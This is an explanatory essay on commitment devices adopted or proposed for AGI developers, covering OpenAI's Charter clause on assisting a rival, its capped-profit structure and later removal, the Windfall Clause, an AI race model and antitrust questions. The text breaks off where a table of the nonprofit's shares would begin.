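# Corporate commitment devices for AGI developers: charters, profit caps, windfall clauses and trusts

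## What a commitment device is, and the legal forms AI developers used

A commitment device is an arrangement that a person or organisation makes now so that breaking a promise later is penalised or impossible. One example is a savings account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal. From 2018 on, several AI developers, and some researchers who study them, designed such devices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A company that owned such systems might become richer and more powerful than any company before it. The designers wanted to settle, while the companies were still small, what a company that succeeded would owe everyone else and who could enforce that obligation.

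Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopted most of the devices. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a charity. It later promised to help a rival under certain conditions, capped what investors could earn and kept a nonprofit in control of the business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose founders came from OpenAI, gave a group of outside trustees the power to elect directors. Researchers at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, which would let any AI firm promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. Company policies on training, testing and releasing models are a different kind of promise, because they govern how staff handle a particular system rather than who runs the company or receives its profits.

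### Why a company would bind its later self

The usual illustration of a commitment device is Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens sing but knew that the song would drive him to join them and die, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later orders. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster quotes Spinoza applying the story to politics. Spinoza wrote that kings instruct their judges to uphold established law even against the king himself, so a judge who refuses an unlawful royal order is still carrying out the king's lasting wish, as the crew did when they left Ulysses tied up. A company's founders can give the same sort of instruction to a board or to trustees.

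*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) examines the traditional view that self-binding is a "cold" decision that forestalls "hot" ones. Companies sometimes act in a panic, but their usual difficulty is closer to what economists call time inconsistency. A plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody has panicked and nothing unexpected has happened. For example, a government does well to announce that it will never pay a ransom, but once kidnappers hold one of its citizens, it may do better to pay.

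A young AI company can foresee several such changes. A promise to share profits costs nothing while there are no profits, but a great deal once staff and investors count on them. A promise to stand aside for a competitor is harder to keep when a competitor is ahead. The people who decide whether to keep these promises also change. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion. Most of the people who bought shares that day had no part in the promises the founders had made three years earlier.

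In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe, the lead researcher on the Windfall Clause, said that companies are primarily vehicles for generating returns to investors, and that this role fits poorly with spreading the gains from AGI widely. The conflict he described does not require anyone to be greedy.

Binding oneself can also be a way to get something from other people. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator who visibly cannot give way often does better than one who can. He extended the idea to promises with an example from company law. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right is useful because it lets a company make promises that others will believe. A company that nobody could sue would find no lenders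 and few customers.

AI developers want this kind of belief from recruits, donors, governments and the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the full report on the proposal, lists what a firm might gain by signing: goodwill, easier hiring and less risk of hostile regulation. These benefits would start on the day of signing, while payment would come much later, if at all. The report presents this timing as a reason for firms to sign. It is equally a reason to watch whether a firm pays when the money is due, because by then the firm will already have received most of the benefit the promise could bring.

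### Why early promises are cheap

The argument specific to AGI is that companies should commit early, while nobody knows which of them will build it, or whether any will. A promise to give up part of the profits costs little to a company that will probably never earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the short first paper on the idea, therefore proposed an *ex ante* commitment, meaning one in force before any single firm has a serious prospect of extreme profits.

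"The Windfall Clause" estimates what such a promise would cost a firm. In its example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from AI by 2060, and has promised to give away about $488 billion every year forever if it does. At a discount rate of 10% a year, roughly the return investors expect from internet software firms, those payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of about $650 million, some 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away in cash that year.

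By the same arithmetic, a firm that signed just before the first payment, already certain of its profits, would take on a burden worth about $4.9 trillion, some 7,500 times as much. These figures rest on invented probabilities and a very simple model of the future, but regardless of either, signing costs more as the profits become more certain.

Uncertainty also gives competitors a reason to agree to share. If five firms each have a one-in-five chance of winning, an agreement to share the winnings costs each of them nothing on average and insures each against losing. Once one firm is clearly ahead, it no longer has that reason to sign. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe connected the idea to the philosophers' "veil of ignorance", saying that people who did not know whether they would live in an industrial country or one that developed later would choose a more equal division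 than today's. The 2020 report added that people negotiate better while circumstances are "calm" than when some are already much richer and others resentful. It called the project time-sensitive because a firm with a clear prospect of windfall profits would find the clause more costly and so be less likely to sign.

O'Keefe and colleagues partly recognised a problem with treating a signature as evidence of commitment. Managers who take their duty to shareholders seriously will sign more readily the less likely they think the windfall is, so a signature is, if anything, evidence that the firm does not expect a windfall soon. This is in tension with O'Keefe's claim in the interview that a binding clause separates developers who are committed to sharing from those who merely say they are. The claim holds only if the promise binds, because the firm then accepts a small chance of an enormous bill,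 which an insincere firm would rather avoid. If the firm can get out of the promise later, signing creates almost no financial risk and is almost no evidence of commitment.

The winning company may also be better able than any other to escape its promise, just when the promise matters most. The 2020 report conceded that a firm owing money under the clause would by definition be among the most powerful actors in the world, able to find loopholes, outspend its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten officials.

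### The legal forms

A promise that a company only publishes has little more than the company's reputation behind it. To make a stronger commitment, the company has to use forms that the law already recognises. OpenAI and Anthropic have used American legal forms, mostly under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate.

A charity has no shareholders, and in the United States it is usually a tax-exempt nonprofit corporation. It may earn a surplus, pay reasonable salaries and own a business, but it may not distribute profits to its founders, its directors or anyone else who controls it. Newman's Own, which O'Keefe and colleagues give as a precedent, is a food company owned solely by a foundation that spends all the profits on charitable causes. The ban on distributing profits makes a charity trustworthy but also keeps it short of capital, since it has no shares to sell.

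A limited partnership can raise money from investors, called limited partners, who stay out of management and can lose no more than they invested. A general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. The partners divide the profits by contract, so they can agree to a profit cap.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a public benefit stated in its founding document. The form allows directors to give up some profit for that benefit and leaves most of the balancing to their judgement.

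Any corporation, PBC or not, can issue several classes of shares with different rights. One class might carry most of the profit and few votes, while another carries the right to elect certain directors but no profit. This lets founders give control to people who have no financial stake in how they use it.

Those people may be the trustees of a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead. Courts were long suspicious of purpose trusts that weren't charitable, because they had no beneficiaries to take failing trustees to court. Some US states, including Delaware, now accept them.

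Everyone who runs one of these bodies owes a fiduciary duty, which means the law requires them to act with care and loyalty on behalf of others, and not for private gain. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, directors of a charity owe it to the charitable mission, and trustees owe it to the beneficiaries or the purpose of the trust.

O'Keefe and colleagues concluded in their 2019 paper that the directors of an ordinary company may promise away a fortune that would otherwise go to shareholders. American courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to management's view of what helps the company, even when the benefit is intangible or uncertain, and assess a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. The paper compared such a promise to a grant of stock options. In 2005, when Facebook was valued at only $100 million,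 it granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options, from which he later made more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum looks absurd in hindsight as pay for running a company of that size, but the grant was reasonable when the board made it. The argument establishes that directors may make an early promise, but not that their successors will keep it.

Shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duty to an ordinary company. A charity has no shareholders, and the public it serves is too scattered to act, so US states have the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, supervise charities. The attorney general can investigate a charity, object to a sale or restructuring, and take its directors to court. For OpenAI, the relevant attorneys general are those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

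### Four questions to ask of any device

Devices built from such different parts are easier to compare with the same questions in hand:

- What triggers it? The trigger is the event that turns a conditional promise into a present duty.
- Whom does it bind: the company, its directors, its investors, a later buyer?
- Who can enforce it, and would they have a reason to?
- Who can change it or cancel it?

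Schelling's best-known example in the 1956 essay, a man buying a house, shows how commitment devices work. The house is worth $20,000 to him, but he wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so would not prove it, so he makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

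The trigger is a sale above $16,000, which is easy to verify. The bet binds the buyer, but it would not bind a brother who bought the house in his place. The third person can enforce the bet and would gain $5,000 by doing so. The bet's weakness is that the third person can also cancel it. Schelling observed that the seller could offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000. The third person would collect nothing from the bet at that price, so the offer is worth taking. The buyer could protect himself by betting with many people, whom the seller would struggle to bring together.

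Vague triggers also make commitments less credible. Schelling, writing about threats, warned that when nobody has defined the limit objectively, both sides will find it convenient to agree that nobody has crossed it. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. The announcement was hard to believe because the agency had not fixed the amounts each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. If an AI company's promise depends on its profits, people can at least refer to audited accounts, whereas someone has to judge how close a developer is to AGI.

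Similar promises can differ in whether they are enforceable. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to donate more than half of their wealth, but the pledge is not binding. Technology entrepreneurs who join the Founders Pledge make a binding commitment to donate a share of what they make from selling their companies. Commitments about AGI are harder to enforce because the intended beneficiary is usually humanity, which cannot go to court. Someone has to hold the right to enforce the commitment on humanity's behalf, and some of the devices give nobody that right.

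Founders who write a promise years in advance know little about the world in which it will apply, so a promise that nobody could ever amend might lock the company into their mistakes. But a promise the company can amend alone is only a statement of its present intentions. Most real devices fall somewhere between, and how firmly they bind the company depends a good deal on whether the people who can amend the promise are the same people it restrains.

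### Chronology

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces its capped-profit company.
- January 2020: O'Keefe and colleagues publish the full Windfall Clause report.
- 2023: Anthropic sets up its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board removes Altman as chief executive, and he returns within days.
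- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalisation, replacing capped interests with ordinary shares.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq.

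## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

In April 2018, while it was still purely a research charity, OpenAI published its Charter, expressing concern that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It would settle the specifics "in case-by-case agreements", and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

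Lawyers and researchers have called this sentence the assist clause, the merge-and-assist clause or the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI's promise would take effect earlier than a profit cap or a windfall clause, which applies after a company has won the race to build AGI. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to drop out of that race.

### The terms and who decides them

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". A value-aligned project might be any project whose leaders want AGI to benefit everyone, or only one without shareholders who expect a profit. A safety-conscious developer might be one that has published a safety policy, or one that has held back a model to its own disadvantage. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a study of US antitrust law, lists public commitments to responsible AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft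 and Google DeepMind. Hardly any developer would therefore fail a test of stated intentions, though a strict test of conduct might exclude them all.

The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" is ambiguous. It may describe a rival that gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still far from it, or one that is about to beat OpenAI to AGI, perhaps by a few weeks. If OpenAI and a rival are nearly level, the promise might apply under the second reading but never would under the first.

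OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" its example trigger, which relies on a numerical forecast. Somebody would have to estimate a competitor's chances of success without seeing its unreleased models, and "success" could mean building AGI or building it safely.

Because OpenAI left the specifics to separate agreements, there may be no trigger for a particular rival until OpenAI negotiates one with it. Felstead asks whether OpenAI has signed any such agreement, and how the parties would determine that the chance of success had passed 50%. He concludes that there is little point in worrying about OpenAI moving the goalposts when "no goalposts exist".

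The clause also leaves open how much OpenAI would have to sacrifice. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined the clause under European competition law and described several ways OpenAI could carry it out. OpenAI could help the leader directly, through joint research, a joint venture or a merger. It could also act alone, by dismissing staff or moving them from AGI to safety research. Hua and Belfield expected that a company keeping such a promise might effectively have to shut down or fundamentally change its business.

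OpenAI decides all of these points, since the Charter gives the judgement to nobody else. Its contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, shows that a tighter arrangement was possible. That contract also attached consequences to the arrival of AGI, and at first OpenAI could declare the arrival itself. *Vow Renewal in Silicon Valley* explains that the two companies later agreed to require verification by a panel of independent experts. The software developer Simon Willison, who traced the history of the Microsoft provision, wrote that it appeared to end in April 2026. Microsoft had money at stake and was able to negotiate for an outside judge, which the people the Charter was meant to protect could not do.

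### The reasoning about races

The Charter expresses concern about races but doesn't explain how a race makes AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had explained this five years earlier with a short mathematical model.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as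 bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Teams keep trimming until the gain and the cost balance:

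se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), or total safety if that figure is above 1.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster. Two teams each choose 0.5, which gives a 50% chance. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. The probabilities are artificial, but fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the risk, which explains the Charter's promise. If OpenAI stops competing, there is one fewer team, and a company willing to help a rival succeed has low enmity almost by definition. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging groups to merge into joint projects. However, they found that extra teams make the outcome safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners.

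In the model, if all the teams know one another's capabilities, a close second can do more for safety by stopping than a distant straggler can, though it also has more to lose. The leader's safety level, s, equals its margin over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, e. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of the third team settles on a safety level of 0.1 while OpenAI races. Once OpenAI drops out, the leader can raise that to 0.4.

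Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when the teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, to 67% when they know everyone's. This complicates OpenAI's promise, because OpenAI has to know how close its rival is to tell whether the promise has been triggered.

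The teams in the model choose how careful to be, but none can quit. A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows when quitting is the better choice. Suppose the chance of a safe outcome is 90% if a laboratory stops and assists its rival, but 70% if both race, and that the laboratory would win the race 40% of the time. Let S be the value it places on a safe outcome, whoever produces it, and W the additional value of winning safely itself. Assisting is then worth 0.9S. Racing is worth 0.7S plus 0.4 × 0.7 × W, or 0.7S + 0.28W. Assisting is better when 0.2S exceeds 0.28W, that is, when S is more than 1.4 times W.

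Comparing S with W helps explain the Charter's conditions. If the laboratory is well behind, with only a 10% chance of winning, S need only exceed 0.35W, so a promise that applies when a rival is ahead is easier to keep. If the rival is careless and assisting it gives only a 75% chance of safety, S must exceed 5.6W, which is a reason to require that the rival be safety-conscious. A third competitor that keeps racing also weakens the case for stopping. If it limits the chance of a safe outcome to 80% even after the laboratory stops, S must exceed 2.8W.

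OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once described the company's preferences in much the same way. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", and that the goal is for AGI to go well for the world. W might be that small for a charity funded by donations. W grows once investors and employees own claims on future profits, although the probabilities of disaster may not have changed.

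### Microsoft's veto over mergers

Microsoft's 2019 investment put the promise under strain little more than a year after OpenAI made it. During the negotiations, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered an added provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. The story comes from a 2026 *New Yorker* report, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Tech Brew, summarising the same report, cites Amodei's own notes as the basis for his demand, so the account is largely his. He later co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and is now its chief executive.

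"Eighty per cent" is probably too high. The word "merger" does not occur in the Charter, and the veto left OpenAI free to stop its own work, lend staff or share safety research. But a merger is the most dependable form of assistance, because it puts both projects' people, models and computers under one management and leaves no second company that could start competing again. After the deal, OpenAI needed consent to merge from an investor that had never signed the Charter and had a commercial interest in OpenAI's success.

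OpenAI was still citing the promise as a safeguard in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented it, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that aligns the company's incentives with a good outcome. The promise had some legal support at the time. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company gave the mission and the Charter's principles precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Managers who kept the promise could have pointed to that agreement if investors complained, but the agreement did not give rival laboratories or members of the public any right to enforce the promise.

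OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and its board's approach to Anthropic about a merger in November 2023 came during a leadership crisis.

### The argument that the trigger had been met

In March 2026 an argument circulated that OpenAI was already breaking its promise. According to daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, Altman's predictions had shortened to put AGI roughly two years away, and public rankings of AI models placed OpenAI's flagship GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google. If AGI was likely within two years and others were ahead, the argument went, the situation already met OpenAI's own example of a trigger, and the company should stop competing.

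The argument has force because OpenAI wrote the promise for a situation in which timelines are short and a competitor is ahead. But neither piece of evidence matches the wording. Altman's forecast was about the arrival of AGI, whereas the example concerns one project's chance of success. If there is a 60% chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, and three laboratories are equally likely to be first, each has a 20% chance of being first, well below even. If "success" means only reaching AGI within the period, in whatever order, all three could have a chance above 50% at once, and it would be unclear who should assist whom.

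Rankings are also weak evidence of who is close to AGI. They compare released models on particular tests, but the laboratories' strongest systems may be unreleased, and a lead of a few points can vanish with the next release. They also cannot establish that Anthropic or Google is value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI could reply that no rival qualifies. That reply would suit OpenAI's interests, but it would be somewhat hard to reconcile with the safety evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models in 2025.

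A more substantial reply is that the rankings had two companies ahead of OpenAI, and the Charter gives no guidance on choosing between them. In the race model, helping the leader widens its margin and lets it take more precautions, while helping the runner-up narrows the margin and has the opposite effect. A laboratory that helped the wrong rival could therefore make the race more dangerous. Stopping without helping anyone would avoid that mistake, but it would fulfill only half the promise.

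Assisting a rival could also concentrate power, because two leading laboratories would be combining their efforts. According to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but it did not explain how to weigh that promise against the promise to assist a rival.

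On balance, the March argument does not establish that OpenAI had a duty to stop. OpenAI would also have trouble proving that it had no such duty, since it has published neither an estimate of any rival's chances nor a list of projects it considers eligible. This is an extreme case of the undefined limits Schelling warned about, because OpenAI can decide on its own that no project has met the promise's conditions.

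### Antitrust law

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, and OpenAI promised to make something close to such an agreement. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Felstead considers the two halves of the promise separately. If OpenAI stopped competing by its own decision, there would be no agreement and so no violation of Section 1. Assisting a rival, however, would presumably require the rival's consent, and the resulting contract might restrict output by taking one competitor's products off the market.

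American courts usually condemn agreements to restrict output without weighing the reasons for them. In less clear-cut cases they apply the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Felstead suggests that a scheme for pausing AI development would have a stronger case for review under this rule if an independent auditor applied objective tests. Such an auditor would also fix the main defect of the Charter's trigger, which is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met. Felstead says only that the clause itself could raise antitrust issues, depending on the facts.

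European law can apply earlier. Hua and Belfield explain that a truly unilateral promise falls outside the European Union's ban on anticompetitive agreements. But a shared understanding may count as an agreement, and companies can break the law by reaching one even if they never act on it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. If other developers answered OpenAI's Charter by announcing clauses of their own, regulators might see the announcements as coordination. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to follow its example.

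This advice discourages the version of the promise that would be easiest to keep, in which every leading laboratory makes it. Each would give up its chances when behind and receive help when ahead, much as firms with equal prospects can insure one another by agreeing to share their winnings. OpenAI appears to be the only developer to have made such a promise, so it has undertaken to help a qualifying rival without any similar commitment in return. Hua and Belfield treat a competitor's clause as hypothetical, and Felstead, writing four years later about cooperation among the leading laboratories, discusses only OpenAI's.

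Hua and Belfield also recommend that companies begin cooperating as early as possible, and that the assisting company continue its research but shift it from products to safety. These steps would lower the legal risk. But early cooperation fits poorly with a promise that OpenAI designed for the final stage of a race, and a company that keeps its researchers can more easily return to competing. Still, the legal difficulty mostly concerns assistance. Under Felstead's analysis, OpenAI could legally stop competing on its own, so US antitrust law would excuse it from at most half of the promise.

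### What became of the wording

OpenAI has left the Charter alone while rewriting other descriptions of its purpose. American charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024:

| Tax year | Change to the mission statement |
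|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018 | Drops the passage about building AI as part of a larger community and sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "benefit humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaces helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
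| 2024 | Cuts the text to one sentence: the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The omission of "safely" from the 2024 filing, which became public in November 2025, drew the most attention. The word had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, though all those before 2022 referred to "safe" AI technology. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reported that it had been in every earlier filing. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, said it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it. OpenAI said the words had changed to serve the same goal.

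Ebrahim's point about accountability is sound, but the new sentence is almost identical to the mission statement in the 2018 Charter, which never contained "safely" either. The 2021 edit is more relevant to the promise to assist a rival. An organisation that wants to help the world build safe AI can do so by helping somebody else, but one that aims to develop and deploy the technology itself has less reason to. The 2024 sentence again leaves open who builds AGI. It no longer includes the assurance that OpenAI is free of the need to make money, which is the main pressure against keeping the promise.

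OpenAI's new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, omits the promise to stop competing and assist. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers some situations that the Charter does not, since a dangerous technical problem could prompt such collaboration even if OpenAI were in the lead. But the passage is a prediction rather than a promise, and OpenAI could collaborate in this way while still competing.

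Altman's new essay left out the promise but did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 with the promise intact. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also required the restructured company to adopt the Charter in October 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), so an essay by the chief executive could hardly repeal it. Desmarais, reporting for Euronews, therefore went further than the documents support in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman pledged in the essay to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention or explain the omission.

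## Limits on what investors could take from OpenAI

OpenAI was still funded by donations when it promised to assist a rival. Within a year it had decided that donations would not be enough, because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership controlled by the nonprofit that could take investors' money. OpenAI limited how much each investor could earn and called the partnership a "capped-profit" company. When Microsoft invested that July, OpenAI set a second limit by offering to license only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI intended both limits to keep the largest gains from AGI out of private hands, but it had abandoned both by the end of April 2026.

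### The order of payment

When it announced the partnership, OpenAI (2019) said that investors and employees would be paid first, each up to a cap negotiated in advance. Investors in the first round, among them Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI expected to agree lower multiples in later rounds, as its progress made the investment less risky. The nonprofit would receive everything left after the capped claims. In an ordinary company, shareholders hold this right to the remainder, called a residual claim, which is why they collect the gains when the company does far better than expected.

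TechCrunch illustrated the cap with a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. If the investment would have returned $400 million without the cap, the investor keeps all of it. If it would have returned $5 billion, the investor receives $1 billion and the other $4 billion goes to the nonprofit.

Investors had no guarantee of being paid by any particular date. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, published in November 2023, OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until it had created AGI. Only board members without a financial stake in the partnership could vote on payouts. The paperwork investors signed began with a large box of warnings, and they agreed that OpenAI's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

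OpenAI expected the nonprofit's claim to be by far the largest. Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that success would make the company worth far more than any company at the time, and that "all but a fraction" of that value would go back to the world. Altman once said that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should certainly not have it. Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, quotes both men.

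The arrangement was a contract, so investors could enforce their right to be paid before the nonprofit and could not raise their caps by themselves. But the nonprofit's board, which controlled the partnership, could agree to raise them, and OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". The nonprofit was much like the third person in Schelling's house-buying example, who stands to collect on the bet but can also cancel it. The public, for whom the nonprofit held its claim, had to rely on the attorneys general to object if it raised the caps.

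### Whether the cap was too high to matter

Some observers thought from the start that a limit of 100 times the investment was too high to limit much, a worry TechCrunch reported on the day of the announcement. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), a post drafted in 2019, compared the figure with the returns from investing early in a very successful company. On that view, OpenAI could become one of the best investments in Silicon Valley's history without the nonprofit receiving anything.

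OpenAI designed its cap on investors' returns to attract them with the returns of a very good start-up, while reserving for the nonprofit whatever AGI might earn beyond that. A high cap does this if AGI is as valuable as OpenAI expected, but not if the company merely becomes very large, which in 2019 was the more likely kind of success.

The cap of 100 times also applied to less of the money than many accounts assume. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post correcting common misunderstandings, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently referring to new investments. Advisor Perspectives (2025) doubted that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could make 100 times the $30 billion it was putting in, since it had arrived late and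 paid a high price. A hundredfold return would have been $3 trillion, while a cap of five times, to take one single-digit example, would have limited SoftBank to $150 billion.

By October 2025, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, even the first investors' cap was within reach. Anyone who had invested when it was worth $5 billion or less would, on paper, have made at least 100 times their money, before allowing for dilution (the fall in each holder's percentage when a company brings in new investors).

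### How OpenAI loosened the cap and then removed it

The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had first loosened the cap through a rule change that would raise it by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* found no acknowledgement of the change from OpenAI. If the increases compound, a cap doubles in about four years and reaches 6.2 times its original level after ten. The investor who put in $10 million could then take up to $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. A cap that grows this fast limits investors only if the company's payouts grow even faster, so the rule would have delayed the nonprofit's share and might have eliminated it.

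OpenAI then raised money on terms that made the old structure expensive to keep. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reported that investors in the two latest funding rounds could demand $26.6 billion back, with interest, if the company did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. Sherwood News reported that $20 billion from SoftBank was at risk if OpenAI missed a deadline at the end of 2025. According to Lovely, SoftBank had yet to pay $22.5 billion, which it approved as the restructuring went through.

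These conditions reversed the usual effect of a commitment device, which is to penalize a company for breaking its promise. OpenAI had promised in 2019 to limit what investors could take, but it now faced a penalty for leaving its structure unchanged. The nonprofit's board ultimately controlled the company that accepted those terms.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove its profit cap. In a letter to staff, published in OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that a "complex capped-profit structure" had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI effort but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Everyone would hold ordinary stock instead, which he described as a change to a simpler structure, not a sale. He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services widely available, and might eventually need trillions.

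Competition gives OpenAI a reason to drop the cap. An investor choosing between several AI companies will pay less for a share whose returns are capped at five times the investment than for an uncapped one. But competition also makes enormous profits less likely, and a cap that is unlikely to be reached costs investors little. Lovely asked why anyone would spend political capital on removing the cap unless investors now saw a real chance of reaching it.

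Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times does not really constrain fundraising. He was probably right about that cap, but OpenAI was no longer offering it to new investors. According to Obsolete, OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds, though it blamed this on the nonprofit's governance.

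In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz makes the better objection that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to future investors and left the caps on money it had already received. He accepts that future investors might refuse capped shares, but lifting the old caps raised no new money. It gave existing investors, including Microsoft, a right to profits that had belonged to the charity. Mowshowitz also doubts that the refund clauses left OpenAI with no choice, because investors who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion were unlikely to ask for their money back when the company was worth $500 billion.

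OpenAI's best answer is that it needed existing investors' consent to restructure. Microsoft could block the change, and SoftBank could withhold money it had not yet paid, which was a more believable threat than asking for a refund. The need for consent explains why OpenAI had to offer investors something, but it does not establish how much they should have received.

### What the nonprofit received

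OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its residual claim for ordinary shares in the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and kept control of the board on terms it had negotiated with the attorneys general. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of the shares at closing:

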